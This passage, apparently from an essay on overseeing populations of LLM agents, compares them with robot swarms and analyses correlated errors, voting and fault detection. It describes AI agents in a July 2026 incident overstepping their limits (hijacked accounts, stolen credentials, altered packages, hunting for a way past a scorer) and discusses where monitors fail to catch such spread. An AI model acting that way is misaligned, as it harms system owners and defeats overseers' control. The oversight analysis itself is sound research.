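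A single agent could also hold others back. One agent asked the board for consent to email the owner of a private dataset from a hijacked account. Another objected that this would be social engineering, and the first agent dropped the plan.

### A flock and an ant colony run by language models

Even when engineers design the group and keep the rules simple, replacing a few lines of code with a language model makes the rates harder to know. Rahman and Schranz compared classical versions of the boids and the ant algorithm with LLM versions that used GPT-4o-mini, a small model that was already far from the best available when they published in 2025.

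| Test | Classical version | LLM version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flocking, 4 boids, 10 steps: time | 0.0019 s | 68.61 s |
| Ant search, 50 steps: time | 14.03 s | 135.76 s |
| Ant search: pheromone on the short path | 37.589 | 44.176 |
| Ant search: pheromone on the long path | 1.665 | 0.187 |

The LLM flock needed 120 prompts and took about 36,000 times as long as the classical one. Its ten steps were too few to show whether a stable flock would have formed, and the LLM sometimes misapplied one of the rules. The LLM boids also had more than local information, because each prompt listed the other boids' positions and velocities and relied on the model to ignore those outside a given radius. A small robot cannot sense neighbors beyond its range.

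In the ant search, the LLM version ended with a much stronger preference for the short path. The classical ants needed 179 steps to reach a similar ratio between the paths, though they still got there sooner, in 49.74 seconds. Rahman and Schranz suggest that the model's reasoning can sometimes work better than strictly following the algorithm. But the result may instead come from the prompt, which asked the model to answer with the name of a path. The names were "short" and "long", which more or less gave away the answer. A model that picks "short" nearly every time will build up a strong trail there without exploring, and will do badly if the short path is ever blocked.

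The engineer of a classical ant colony knows the probability that an ant takes each path because she wrote the formula for it. In an LLM colony, she has to measure that probability, and it may change if she rewords the prompt or replaces the model. The times in the table will quickly become outdated as models get faster, but this difficulty will remain for any model without a known formula for its choices.

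### Capable members in clumsy groups

Several studies have found that groups of capable models coordinate poorly, so the discussion above may overstate what LLM agents can do together. *Benchmarking LLMs' Swarm Intelligence* (Ruan et al., 2025) introduced SwarmBench, in which models control agents on a two-dimensional grid. Each agent sees only the squares around it and can communicate only locally. The five tasks are pursuit, synchronisation, foraging, flocking and transport. Models such as o4-mini and DeepSeek-V3 showed rudimentary coordination, but struggled to plan far ahead or adapt their strategy when they could see so little.

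Groups of agents with assigned roles have trouble too. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) examines records from seven popular frameworks for building teams of agents and identifies 14 kinds of failure. It sorts them into faults in the system's design, breakdowns between agents and inadequate checking of results. In some of the breakdowns, agents withheld information that others needed or ignored what others had said.

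The results also depend heavily on the task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2025) compared single agents with four team structures across 180 combinations of model, structure and task. A central coordinator improved performance by about 81% on financial analysis, which divides easily into parallel parts. On planning tasks where each step depends on the one before, every team structure did 39 to 70% worse than a single agent.

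These studies used older models than those in the July 2026 incident, but the newer agents were often clumsy too. Wijk and colleagues describe one that proposed a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, heard nothing and went ahead. Another asked the others to leave some shared files alone, but one of them overwrote the files anyway. The coordinator complained of "too many duplicate efforts". In a more successful case, when the agent responsible for a shared file went silent, a teammate announced a countdown, waited for objections and restored the file, and the first agent thanked it after returning. The investigators could not tell how much of the coordination helped the agents achieve their aims and how much distracted them.

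Poor coordination limits what a group can achieve, but it does much less to limit how far one member can move the group, because copying is easier than coordinating. Four agents carrying a heavy object across a grid must adjust to one another at every step, and a mistake by any of them can spoil the attempt. An agent that reads a working method for getting into a server only has to run it. Hundreds can do so at once, and the damage accumulates even with plenty of duplication and confusion. Evidence that groups coordinate badly is therefore some reassurance about ambitious joint projects, such as the failed search for a general way past the scorer, but little reassurance about the spread of one dangerous discovery.

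### Robot swarms that have leaders or language models

Robot swarms can have leaders too, so a roboticist might object that the comparison so far is unfair. *Self-organizing Nervous Systems for Robot Swarms* (Zhu, Oguz and colleagues, 2024) describes swarms that build their own chain of command. Every robot starts as the "brain" of a group of one and tries to recruit the robots it meets. When two groups merge, one brain gives up its position. The robots then pass sensor information up the hierarchy from neighbour to neighbour, and instructions down. If the brain fails, the nearest robot replaces it and keeps the same mission goals.

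The arrangement withstands heavy losses. In simulations with 65 robots, Zhu and colleagues gave each robot, including the brain, a one-in-three or two-in-three chance of failing. In all 50 trials at each level, the surviving robots that weren't physically stuck reorganised and carried on. When the whole swarm lost its vision or its communications for 30 seconds, it recovered, leaving behind at most three robots. But in tests with real robots, losing a flying robot cut off some of the ground robots below it in the hierarchy.

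In one of the missions, a robot becomes the leader through a discovery. The swarm comes to a wall with two openings, the robots that see them vote based on size, and the robot that first proposed the winning opening becomes the new brain. JAN183411 came to direct part of the attack in much the same way, after it got its code running.

A robot that becomes the swarm's new brain has much less freedom than an LLM agent that takes over from another. All the robots run an identical program, and engineers set their goals and range of possible behaviours before the mission starts. A new brain can lead the swarm through the left opening or the right one, but it cannot give the swarm a different goal, so an engineer can predict what the group will do without knowing which robot will lead it. The agent that inherited PHASEONE10841's notes also had the same assigned task as its predecessor, but an observer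 who knew the task could predict very little about the projects the agent would start.

The robots also have an explicit hierarchy in which each has a defined place, so an overseer with access to the swarm's data can look up which robot is currently the brain. Nobody had such a record for the July agents. Wijk and colleagues at first thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the joint projects, and learned only on their third visit that it was part of an agent's name.

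Robots with language models would lose much of this predictability. *How foundation models will revolutionize robot swarms*, a viewpoint article by Strobel, Dorigo and Fritz (2026), proposes two uses for large trained models on board the robots. One is to write new control programs, and the other is to read sensor data and messages and choose actions. The same researchers had earlier released LLM2Swarm, software for trying out such ideas. The article reports no new experiment, but it gives an example in which a robot photographs a loose bolt and tries to call a function for handling it, which doesn't exist. The robot's model writes the missing function and distributes it to the rest of the swarm.

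In that example, one robot's response to one bolt changes what every other robot can do. This is meant as an advantage, and in a disaster area it might well be one, but the engineer's list of states and rates is out of date as soon as the function spreads. Strobel and colleagues warn that a compromised robot might reprogram others through its messages, that the swarm's behaviour is not guaranteed to match expectations, and that in the worst case people could lose control of it. They also expect new code to be harder to check during a mission than before it, because a simulation run on the robots cannot cover everything they may encounter in the real world.

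An engineer can therefore still monitor a group that has a leader, as long as the leader's choices stay within limits the engineer knows. That condition fails when one member can give the others new abilities, which could happen with robots as well as software agents. One remedy Strobel and colleagues suggest is an allowlist, which restricts a model to a fixed set of commands. This would restore some predictability but give up some of the flexibility that made the language model attractive.

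### What to watch besides the totals

Group-level monitoring is still worthwhile because it takes little effort and large groups leave large traces. The overload of the package store on 4 July set off a security investigation, and the rebuilt store filled with about 20 million entries in the area the agents used. In a first inspection, Wijk and colleagues found that fewer than 5% of the entries outside the message board looked like the result of legitimate use. An overseer could have noticed this by checking what share of the entries were real software packages, without reading a message or identifying an agent.

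An overseer can also detect a change of rate from totals, by measuring the rate repeatedly instead of assuming it. In the example with 500 agents, about 29% have joined an hour after b rises to 0.5, compared with 21% at the old rate. That difference of about 40 agents is hard to miss, and an overseer who notices it then has roughly six hours before the share reaches 90%. But the overseer has to know which agents have joined, and for LLM agents even a headcount may depend on checking individual members. A robot that carries a parcel is easy to recognise, whereas the investigators had to run a language model over all the transcripts to count about 700 attackers.

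Overseers who monitor individual agents must also track who influences whom. Many transcripts run to millions of tokens, so overseers can't read them all closely and need a way to choose among them. Wijk and colleagues tested one way to do this after the event. A language model scored from 1 to 5 how much each important message changed the behaviour of the agent that read it. They then added up the squares of the scores, so that one message that redirected an agent counted for more than several that it barely used. The highest-ranked post contained code for placing altered programs in the package store. A similar ranking, updated while agents run, would direct overseers to agents whose messages others act on, and to notes that a successor is about to inherit. Nobody has yet shown that this works live, and the scores depend on another model's judgement.

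Such a ranking would also come too late for some discoveries, because it shows an agent's influence only after others have responded. When 38148c found working credentials on 10 July, the overseer's best chance was to notice them in its output before anyone else had used them. That requires checking every agent, however ordinary it has looked until then, for a few kinds of event, such as finding a working password for someone else's system or connecting to a machine outside the test.

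## Why more copies of one model add little redundancy

The second oversight lesson is that larger groups are more robust. An overseer who cannot check every agent closely may expect that if one gets something wrong, another will catch it. This assumes that agents fail independently. Roboticists have doubted the lesson even when robots do fail independently, because some broken robots do more harm than missing ones.

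### Broken robots that hold the others back

In *Safety in Numbers* (2005), Winfield and Nembrini examined a swarm of small wheeled robots that stay together by radio. Each robot broadcasts its identity and those of its neighbours, and turns back when it starts to lose contact with the group. The swarm moves to a beacon and surrounds it, as marine robots might one day surround an oil spill.

Winfield and Nembrini used failure mode and effect analysis, in which an engineer lists the ways each part can fail and works out what each failure does to the whole system. They paired six robot faults with five swarm behaviours. Of the 30 combinations, 15 had no effect on the swarm, nine had a minor effect and six had a serious one.

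A complete loss of power turned out to be the least serious fault, because the other robots drive around a dead one. A robot whose motors fail while its radio still works is much worse. It keeps signalling its presence and its neighbours keep trying to stay near it, so it can hold the whole swarm in place. Engineers call this a partial failure, meaning that the robot is still active but behaves incorrectly.

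Partial failures change the arithmetic of numbers. If p₁ is the probability that a robot's motors fail, p₆ the probability that it dies completely, and N the number of robots, Winfield and Nembrini's model gives the swarm's reliability as

R = (1 − p₁)^N − p₆^N

The first term is the chance that no robot becomes an anchor, and the second is the chance that every robot is dead. Extra robots make it less likely that all of them die, but more likely that at least one becomes an anchor. With p₆ at 0.1 and p₁ at 0.001, the most reliable swarm has three or four robots. Winfield and Nembrini caution that the model treats a single anchor as fatal, though in simulation the swarm sometimes pulled free, and that a group this small may not produce the desired behaviour.

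They still concluded that swarms deserve to be called robust, in part because a swarm has no shared component whose failure would stop every robot. That conclusion covers random faults, such as a worn motor, but they set aside systematic errors, which are mistakes in the design. A bug in the program that every robot runs would be a systematic error, and so is a mistake that every copy of a base model tends to make.

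### Ten robots and the k-out-of-N formula

Bjerknes and Winfield, in *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, broke robots on purpose. They used a swarm of ten e-pucks, small wheeled laboratory robots, that moves towards an infrared beacon. Each e-puck could detect whether the beacon's light was falling on it, but not where the beacon was. Robots in the light kept slightly further from their neighbours than robots in the shade, which pushed the group towards the beacon as long as it had at least five robots.

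The experiment included ten trials of each condition. Each trial measured the swarm's "self-repair time", which is how long it took to leave the failed robots behind.

| Failure | Mean self-repair time |
| --- | --- |
| None (time to cover the same distance) | 328 s |
| One dead robot | 387 s |
| Two dead robots | 453 s |
| One robot with failed motors only | 879 s |
| Two robots with failed motors only | 1,279 s |

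With two partial failures, the swarm reached the beacon in only six of the ten runs, and up to three healthy robots stayed behind with the broken ones.

To predict what would happen in larger swarms, Bjerknes and Winfield used a standard model from reliability engineering. A k-out-of-N system works as long as at least k of its N parts work. If q is the probability that one robot is still working at time t, the reliability of the swarm is

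R(t) = Σ C(N, i) qⁱ (1 − q)^(N − i), summed from i = k to N, with q = e^(−t/M)

C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i robots out of N, and M is the average time before a robot fails. The formula adds the probabilities of having exactly k working robots, k + 1, and so on up to N. Bjerknes and Winfield set M at eight hours, a figure from another team's two-year record of 13 robots. They set k at 90% of N because the swarm of ten had always recovered from one partial failure but not from two.

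Larger swarms also take longer to repair themselves. This swarm's width grows with the square root of N and its speed falls with the square root of N, so the time it needs to get clear of a failed robot grows in proportion to N, at about 88 seconds per robot. A swarm of 40 therefore needs almost an hour. Each robot has about an 11% chance of failing in that time, so four or five failures are likely. The swarm can tolerate four, so its reliability is only about 0.5. The same calculation gives a reliability of about 0.96 for ten robots and almost zero for a hundred.

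Only the ten-robot results come from experiments, and Bjerknes and Winfield say that the 90% threshold may not hold for larger swarms. Their result also concerns robots that need one another to do the task. If each robot could finish the work alone, a broken one would hold back fewer of the others. Better robots improved the modelled swarm. Raising M from 8 to 24 hours increased the swarm size at which reliability is 0.9 from 20 robots to 70.

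A crashed LLM agent is like a dead robot, and software can start another copy in seconds. More typically, an agent fails only partially, since one that has misunderstood something usually keeps working. For example, the mistaken belief about the scorer kept hundreds of the July agents busy for days. Robots in a swarm can move away from a broken member, but a mistaken note in a shared store stays where every new agent will find it.

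### What correlation does to an average

The k-out-of-N formula assumes that robots fail independently, so shared faults are not the cause of the swarm's poor results. Copies of one base model do share faults, even though their histories differ and each picks its next words partly by chance.

Suppose an overseer asks n agents how many hours a repair will take and averages their answers. Each answer has an error with variance s², a measure of how widely the errors spread. If the errors are independent, the average has a variance of s²/n, so a hundred agents cut it to a hundredth. Now let r be the correlation between the errors of any two agents. The variance of the sum then has n terms of s², one for each agent, and n(n − 1) terms of rs², one for each ordered pair. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

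s² [1 + (n − 1)r] / n

The effective number of agents, n_eff, is the number of independent agents whose average would have the same variance. Setting s²/n_eff equal to the expression above gives

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

| Agents | r = 0.01 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 2.9 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 50.3 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
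| 1,200 | 92.4 | 9.9 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

With a correlation of 0.3, 1,200 agents provide about as much redundancy as 3.3 independent ones, only slightly more than ten agents would. The effective number cannot exceed 1/r, however many copies the overseer adds. Nobody has measured r for the agents in the July incident, and 0.3 is only an illustration. But the table shows that even a correlation of 0.01 removes more than nine-tenths of the benefit of having 1,200 agents.

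### Different developers, similar mistakes

An obvious remedy is to use models from several companies. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested how different such models are. They took the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from Helm, a public leaderboard, and those of 349 models to 12,032 questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong answer on the questions both got wrong.

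On Helm, where each question has three wrong options, two models that both answered wrongly would pick the same option a third of the time if they chose at random. The average pair did so 60% of the time. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have nine wrong options, the average was 42%, against about 13% by chance. This makes voting less reliable, because a right answer with only a few votes can win when the wrong votes are scattered but can lose when they agree.

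More accurate models were more likely to give the same wrong answer when they erred, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. One reason could be that better models make fewer random mistakes, so more of their remaining mistakes are on questions that mislead all of them. Faulty answer keys could also contribute, because when the key is wrong, two models that both give the true answer count as making the same mistake.

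The count covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it doesn't measure how often they fail together. Kota (2026) measured this directly in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*. People on a prediction market bet on events, and someone then has to rule on what happened. Kota had three models, from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Meta, make these rulings on 1,189 questions with known outcomes. The pairwise correlations between their errors were 0.53, 0.58 and 0.69.

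Each of the three models was right about 82% of the time. If their errors were independent, a majority vote would be right about 91% of the time. The actual vote was right 82.9% of the time, half a percentage point above the best single model. All three models agreed on 978 questions, and about 114 of those answers were wrong. Independent errors would have produced about seven unanimous wrong answers.

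Some of this correlation came from the evidence the models shared. Kota gave all three the same search results, and when these did not mention that the actor Glen Powell had hosted an episode of *Saturday Night Live*, all three ruled that he had not. Judges with separate sources might have failed together less often. But agents in a real population often read the same files, so their overseer also has to deal with correlation from shared evidence.

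### What agreement means after agents have talked

Exchanging messages can make agents' errors more alike. In *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared panels of agents that answered separately with panels that communicated in four different patterns, to test whether the share of agents that chose the winning answer reliably indicated its chance of being right.

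When agents communicated in a chain on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the share of agents backing an answer overstated the chance that it was correct, because agents had influenced one another into agreeing on wrong answers. When agents answered school mathematics problems separately, the vote share understated that chance, because the wrong answers were spread over many different numbers and none had much support. An overseer who sees 80% of agents agree therefore needs to know whether they had communicated.

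Huang and colleagues built a program that estimates how far to trust a panel of agents, partly by comparing the panel's run with one in which the same agents answer alone. Given one right and one wrong panel answer, the program ranked the right one higher about 84% of the time, compared with 73% for the plain vote share. Training it requires many questions with known answers, which an overseer may not have for the tasks she cares about.

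The further evidence in Kota's thesis that discussion does harm is weaker than it looks. When the three models read one another's reasoning before a final vote, accuracy was only 76.1%. Kota attributes the drop to confident models talking others out of correct answers. But persuasion can explain very little of it, because only 88 answers changed during the debate, 45 for the worse and 43 for the better. Accuracy was also lower on questions where all three models had agreed before any debate, at about 80%, against 88% for unanimous answers in the run without debate.

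### Three observers who misread the same teammate

Beaumaster and Schrater (2026), in *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, found that progress in AI does not strengthen redundancy the way it would if better models made fewer mistakes and the remaining ones were unrelated. They used Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which each player sees everyone's cards except their own and has to rely on hints from the others.

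Each of four simulated players had a hidden convention for reading hints. Under one convention, a colour hint meant "play the newest card it touches" and a rank hint meant "keep these cards". Under the other, these meanings were swapped. A player giving a hint had to work out which convention the receiver used. Each player had three teammates, so the team had three chances to read that player correctly.

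Beaumaster and Schrater gave five language models the record of the first two rounds of each of 250 games and asked them to identify each player's convention. They took three separate answers from one model to represent three observers with the same base model. The table covers only players who had received a hint in those rounds, because the record contained no evidence about the others.

| Model behind all three observers | One observer right | All three wrong | All three wrong if independent | Effective number |
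| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 67.6% | 15.8% | 3.4% | 1.64 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.0% | 12.6% | 1.8% | 1.54 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.5% | 11.7% | 0.7% | 1.31 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 87.5% | 9.0% | 0.2% | 1.16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 88.5% | 9.0% | 0.15% | 1.11 |

A single observer was wrong 32% of the time with the weakest model and 11% of the time with the strongest, Opus 5.5. The chance that all three copies of a model were wrong together fell only from 16% to 9%. If their errors had been independent, it would have fallen from 3.4% to 0.15%, so three copies of Opus 5.5 failed together about 60 times as often as independence predicts.

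The better models had mostly eliminated errors that vary from one answer to the next. Their remaining errors were blind spots, cases that a model gets wrong nearly every time. When one answer from GPT-5.4-mini misread a player who had received a hint, three further answers all made the same mistake 41% of the time, compared with 78% for Opus 5.5. Letting Opus 5.5 think for longer did not help. At its highest effort setting, it used 13 times as much text per answer but was no more accurate about these players, and three copies were still worth only 1.10 observers.

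Much of the shared error comes from the situations, since some players' moves would mislead almost anyone. Beaumaster and Schrater estimated how often copies of a model would fail together if these differences in difficulty were the only cause. Difficulty accounted for all the joint failures in the two weakest models, but copies of Opus 5.5 failed together 1.66 times as often as difficulty alone would predict. People also fail together to some extent. In a large collection of forecasts, three people were all wrong 2.7 times as often as independent forecasters of the same accuracy would be.

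### Two meanings of "effective number"

The last column of the table uses a different effective number from the one for averages. Beaumaster and Schrater ask how many independent observers of the same accuracy would all be wrong equally often. If p is the error rate of one observer and P the chance that all of them are wrong, the answer is the m for which p^m = P, or

m = ln P / ln p

The number of independent agents a group is equivalent to can be much higher for averaging than for avoiding a failure of every agent at once. Suppose 13 agents are each wrong on 5% of tasks. On one task in ten they are all right or all wrong together, and on the rest they err independently. The correlation between any two agents is then 0.1. For averaging, they are equivalent to 13/(1 + 12 × 0.1), or about 5.9 independent agents. But all 13 are wrong on about 0.5% of tasks, as often as 1.8 independent agents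 would be. An overseer who worries about rare disasters should use the second number, because the first could mislead her badly.

### When it helps to fail together

Shared errors aren't always harmful. Beaumaster and Schrater illustrate this with two beliefs, each wrong 20% of the time.

| When the task fails | Independent errors | Fully shared errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Either belief is wrong | 36% | 20% |
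| Both beliefs are wrong | 4% | 20% |

When a single error is enough to ruin a task, shared errors are better because they ruin fewer tasks than errors that occur separately. But when one correct belief is enough to save the task, shared errors remove the protection a second belief would give. Each belief is 80% accurate in both cases, so an overseer who knows only her agents' accuracy cannot tell whether shared errors help or hurt.

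These percentages come from simple arithmetic. In the experiments, the harm from shared errors showed up more clearly than the benefit. Beaumaster and Schrater played Hanabi with simulated errors, either independent or shared by all observers. In versions that allow at least two fatal mistakes, one observer who reads a player correctly can often save that player's important cards, and sharing the errors removed 17 to 35% of what a team could gain by knowing the conventions. They had predicted that shared errors would help overall in a version where a single misplayed card can end the game, but the benefit and the harm cancelled out. Data from human forecasters gave better support for the benefit. Among the most accurate third, three forecasters were all right on 64.5% of questions, compared with the 55.5% expected if their errors were independent.

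A company might have both cases in one process. If ten copies of an agent each write one part of a program and every part must work, it is better for their bad days to coincide. If three copies then check the finished program, the company wants at least one of them to notice a fault that the others miss. Oversight mostly relies on redundancy of this second sort, where correlation hurts. (An overseer program that runs on the agents' own base model is in a similar position to the third copy.)

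### A claim that voting survives almost any correlation

Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) are far more optimistic in *The Six Sigma Agent*. They work for Lyzr, which sells agent software. Their design breaks a job into small steps, has several agents do each step, and takes the answer with the most votes. They claim that agents that are each wrong 5% of the time can together meet the Six Sigma manufacturing standard, which allows 3.4 defects per million opportunities.

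The claim is correct if errors are independent. A majority vote among five such agents is wrong about 0.12% of the time, and one among 13 is wrong about once in a million. Patel and colleagues also write that a vote among 11 agents can tolerate an error correlation of about 0.99. If that were true, the points made so far in this section would matter little for voting.

Their own bound implies the opposite. Let P now be the error rate of the vote when the agents are independent. With a correlation of r, Patel and colleagues put the error rate of the vote at no more than

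(1 − r)P + rp

The derivation assumes a situation like the example with 13 agents. In a share r of cases, all the agents act as one, so the vote is wrong as often as a single agent. In the other cases, the vote is as accurate as one among independent agents. If a single agent's error rate is p = 0.05 and r = 0.1, the cases where the agents act as one alone contribute rp = 0.005, or 5,000 errors per million, which is about 1,500 times the target.

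The figure of 0.99 comes from a slip in the algebra. To find the largest tolerable correlation, we set the bound equal to the target T and solve for r:

r = (T − P) / (p − P)

Patel and colleagues give the maximum correlation as (p − T)/(p − P), but this is 1 minus the correct value. For 13 agents, the correct formula gives a maximum of about 0.00005. For 11 agents, no correlation is low enough, because even a vote among independent agents would make about 5.8 errors per million. Their own theorem on the number of agents also requires 13.

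The same correlation can arise without agents switching between acting as one and acting independently. For example, some tasks may be harder than others for every agent, with the error rate varying smoothly from task to task (usually modeled with a beta distribution). With the same average error of 5% and the same correlation of 0.1, a majority vote of 13 agents is then wrong about 3,200 times per million. The exact figure depends on the pattern of correlation, but under both patterns the design misses its target by a factor of about a thousand.

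Patel and colleagues report that their system reached 3.4 defects per million in three business uses. They also report a correlation of about 0.08 between models from different families, which by their formula would leave up to 4,000 errors per million. The two figures are hard to reconcile under that formula, and directly confirming so low a defect rate would take a million or more checked answers. Patel and colleagues later concede that voting cannot correct systematic errors that all the agents share.

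Voting is still useful. In the example with a correlation of 0.1, 13 votes reduce errors from 50,000 per million to about 5,000. Most of that gain comes from the first five votes, which reduce errors to about 6,000. The other eight remove only some of the remaining random errors and none of the shared ones.

Patel and colleagues also justify a simple majority by treating wrong answers as "crash faults", the term engineers use for machines that stop responding. But a wrong answer is more like the robot with failed motors, because the agent that gives it still takes part in the vote. (Engineers set stricter thresholds for Byzantine members, which may behave in any way at all, including sending false messages.)

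### What a mix of models can buy

Mixing base models reduces joint failure. Beaumaster and Schrater formed teams of three observers, each using a different Claude model. Individually, these observers were right about hinted players 82.6% of the time on average, compared with 88.5% for Opus 5.5. Yet all three were wrong at once only 7.5% of the time, compared with 9.0% for three copies of Opus.

The improvement is small compared with the drop to 0.5% joint failure that would be expected if that team's models failed independently. Mixing models seems to remove the blind spots specific to one model but not the cases that mislead all of them. Replacing one of the Claude models with GPT-5.4-mini, from a different developer, left joint failure at 7.5%. But GPT-5.4-mini was the least accurate of the five models, so the comparison doesn't show what a strong model from another developer would add.

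Kim and colleagues' results also suggest that switching to a model from another company would remove only a small part of the above-chance agreement in models' mistakes. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, two models from one company agreed in their mistakes about seven percentage points more often than comparable models from different companies, and the average for all pairs was 42%. In a separate hiring simulation, 20 firms each chose a model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About a fifth of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3% if the firms had ranked people at random. Part of that gap is legitimate, because models should agree about applicants who are plainly unsuited to the job, but applicants still had far fewer than 20 separate chances.

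An overseer of a mixed group can treat disagreement as a good reason to ask a person. When Kota's three models were unanimous, they were right 88% of the time, but when they split two to one, the majority was right only 58% of the time. On the 563 questions where the models were unanimous and also reported high confidence, they were right 98% of the time, though Kota set the confidence threshold using the same questions, so a new set might give a lower figure. When they were unanimous without high confidence, they were right only 75% of the time. Copies of one model with strong blind spots would give fewer useful warnings, because they tend to be wrong unanimously.

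Giving agents different things to read may matter as much as giving them different models. Beaumaster and Schrater found that forecasters with the same training shared no more errors than forecasters with different training. Forecasters on the same team, who could see one another's forecasts, were wrong together about 15% more often than forecasters on different teams. The organisers may not have assigned people to teams at random, so the teams could have differed in other ways. Still, the software company whose agents all obey one notes file would gain little by buying its package agent from another developer, because the new agent would read the same note and skip the same test. For a second opinion on whether the test is faulty, the company would have to ask an agent that has not seen the note, preferably one with a different base model.

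Before relying on such an arrangement, the company can measure how often its agents fail together. It can test them on past cases with known answers, counting each agent's errors and the cases that every agent gets wrong. If three agents are each wrong on 10% of 1,000 cases and their errors are independent, all three should miss about one case. If all three miss the same 60 cases, the company is paying for three agents but getting little more protection than one would provide.

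## Finding the faulty member when most share the fault

Shared errors also make it harder to apply the fourth oversight lesson, which is to isolate the odd one out. Swarm engineers program robots either to look for a neighbour whose behaviour is rare or to ignore the most extreme values that their neighbours report. Both methods work against a few bad members among many good ones.

### How robots recognise a rare behaviour

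A robot can check itself for faults, but one with a dead power supply can't report anything, so engineers also have robots check one another. Tarapore, Christensen and Timmis (2017), in *Generic, scalable and decentralized fault detection for robot swarms*, designed such a system for e-pucks and tested it in simulation. It works in ten-second rounds:

1. Each robot reduces what it sees of a neighbour to six yes-or-no features. They record whether the neighbour has had other robots very close to it, or slightly further off, for most of the last ten seconds; whether it is moving and whether it changes direction; and whether it turns when others are near and when it is alone. Robots then exchange observations and settle each feature by majority vote.
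2. Six features allow 64 patterns. Each robot counts how many of the robots around it show each pattern, and feeds the counts into a small simulation of an immune system, in which some cells attack a pattern and others hold the attack back. If many robots show the pattern, the restraining cells win and the robot accepts it as normal. If few do, the attacking cells win and the robot marks it as abnormal.
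3. In the last second of the round, robots exchange verdicts. A robot that has received more than five votes about a neighbour adds the majority's verdict to a list, which then spreads through the swarm.

This program counts whatever most of the nearby robots are doing as normal, without a fixed description of a healthy robot, so it works unchanged whether the swarm is flocking, foraging or spreading out. When Tarapore and colleagues made all 20 robots switch from one behaviour to another and back, false alarms averaged no more than about 1%.

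The detection trials had 19 healthy robots and one faulty one. When all the robots had the same job, the swarm recognised the faulty robot about 89% of the time on average if it had a broken motor, or front sensors that constantly reported an obstacle or gave random readings. It did worse when a fault barely affected behaviour. For example, a flocking robot that couldn't sense nearby obstacles often looked normal because its neighbours moved out of its way.

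The false alarms show the method's limits more clearly. In two flocking trials, all but one to five of the robots joined the flock within 30 seconds. The rest were healthy but wandered for 40 to 120 seconds before they came across it. The swarm marked them as abnormal because the system can't distinguish a broken robot from a healthy one that hasn't joined the flock. Tarapore and colleagues point out that these robots were behaving abnormally, although nothing was wrong with them.

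No trial had more than one faulty robot. If 15 of the 20 had the same broken wheel and drove in circles, circling would be the common pattern, and the swarm would report the five robots that could still drive straight as faulty.

### Averaging without the extremes

Sometimes a swarm has to agree on a number, such as a temperature or the position of a meeting point. If every robot repeatedly averages its neighbours' values with its own, one faulty robot that keeps broadcasting a wild value can drag the whole group towards it. LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, analysed a remedy that engineers call W-MSR, for "weighted mean-subsequence-reduced". It makes no attempt to work out who is faulty. The designer chooses F, the largest number of faulty members the group should withstand, and at each step every healthy member does the following:

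1. It compares its neighbours' values with its own.
2. It discards the F highest of the values above its own, or all of them if there are fewer than F.
3. It discards the F lowest of the values below its own in the same way.
4. It replaces its own value with a weighted average of that value and the ones it has kept.

In symbols, the new value of member i is

xᵢ(t + 1) = Σ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t)

where j runs over i itself and the neighbours it kept, and the weights wᵢⱼ are positive and add up to 1.

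Suppose a robot measures 20 degrees and its neighbours report 18, 19, 21, 22 and 90. With F = 1, it drops the 90 and the 18, and the plain average of the remaining four values, including its own, is 20.5. If it had kept every value, it would have moved to about 31.7. The robot loses a good reading by dropping the 18, but it still has other good readings to use.

The network also needs enough links. If it contains two camps, one reporting 10 and the other 30, and no robot has more than F neighbours in the other camp, every robot will discard all the values from the other side and the camps will never agree. *Toward Resilient Monitoring and Control of Distributed Cyber Physical Systems*, a set of slides on the method, therefore requires a minimum number of members with enough influence from outside their own group. The precise condition is (r, s)-robustness with r and s both equal to F + 1.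 For any two separate groups in the network, either every member of one group must have at least r neighbours outside its own group, or at least s members of the two groups combined must. If everyone is connected to everyone else, the condition reduces to a simple majority of healthy members, n ≥ 2F + 1.

Within that limit, the healthy members come to agree on a value within the range they started from, even if, as LeBlanc and colleagues assume, the compromised members know the whole network and what the others intend. *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Asynchronous Robust Networks* (LeBlanc and Koutsoukos, 2012) presents a related version for networks without a common clock, which also lets the adversaries collude but requires each of them to send the same message to all its neighbours. Even specialists can get the details of such guarantees wrong. *Formally verified asymptotic consensus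 in robust networks* (2022), which presents a computer-checked proof for W-MSR, reports several missing steps in the original proof and imprecise wording in its main theorem.

The same robot, still measuring 20 degrees, might instead have one healthy neighbour reporting 19 and four faulty ones reporting 90. With F still at 1, it drops one of the 90s and also the 19, which was the only other correct reading. The remaining readings average 72.5, so following the procedure exactly moves the robot most of the way to the wrong answer.

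### How many liars a group can outvote

Byzantine members, which may do anything at all, can also tell different members different things. Pease, Shostak and Lamport proved in 1980 that a group whose members can't sign their messages needs

n ≥ 3f + 1

members to be sure of agreement when f of them are Byzantine.

The case of three members shows why a simple majority isn't enough. A decides whether the group should stop or go and tells B and C, who then compare what they heard. Suppose B heard "stop" from A, but C reports that A said "go". Either A told them different things or C is lying. If C is lying, A is healthy and B should follow its order to stop. B can't tell the two cases apart, so it must stop in both. By the same reasoning, C must go if it heard "go". So when A is the liar, B stops and C goes, and the two healthy members fail to agree. If A had to sign its messages, C could not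 forge one, so a signed "go" passed on by C would show B that A had said both.

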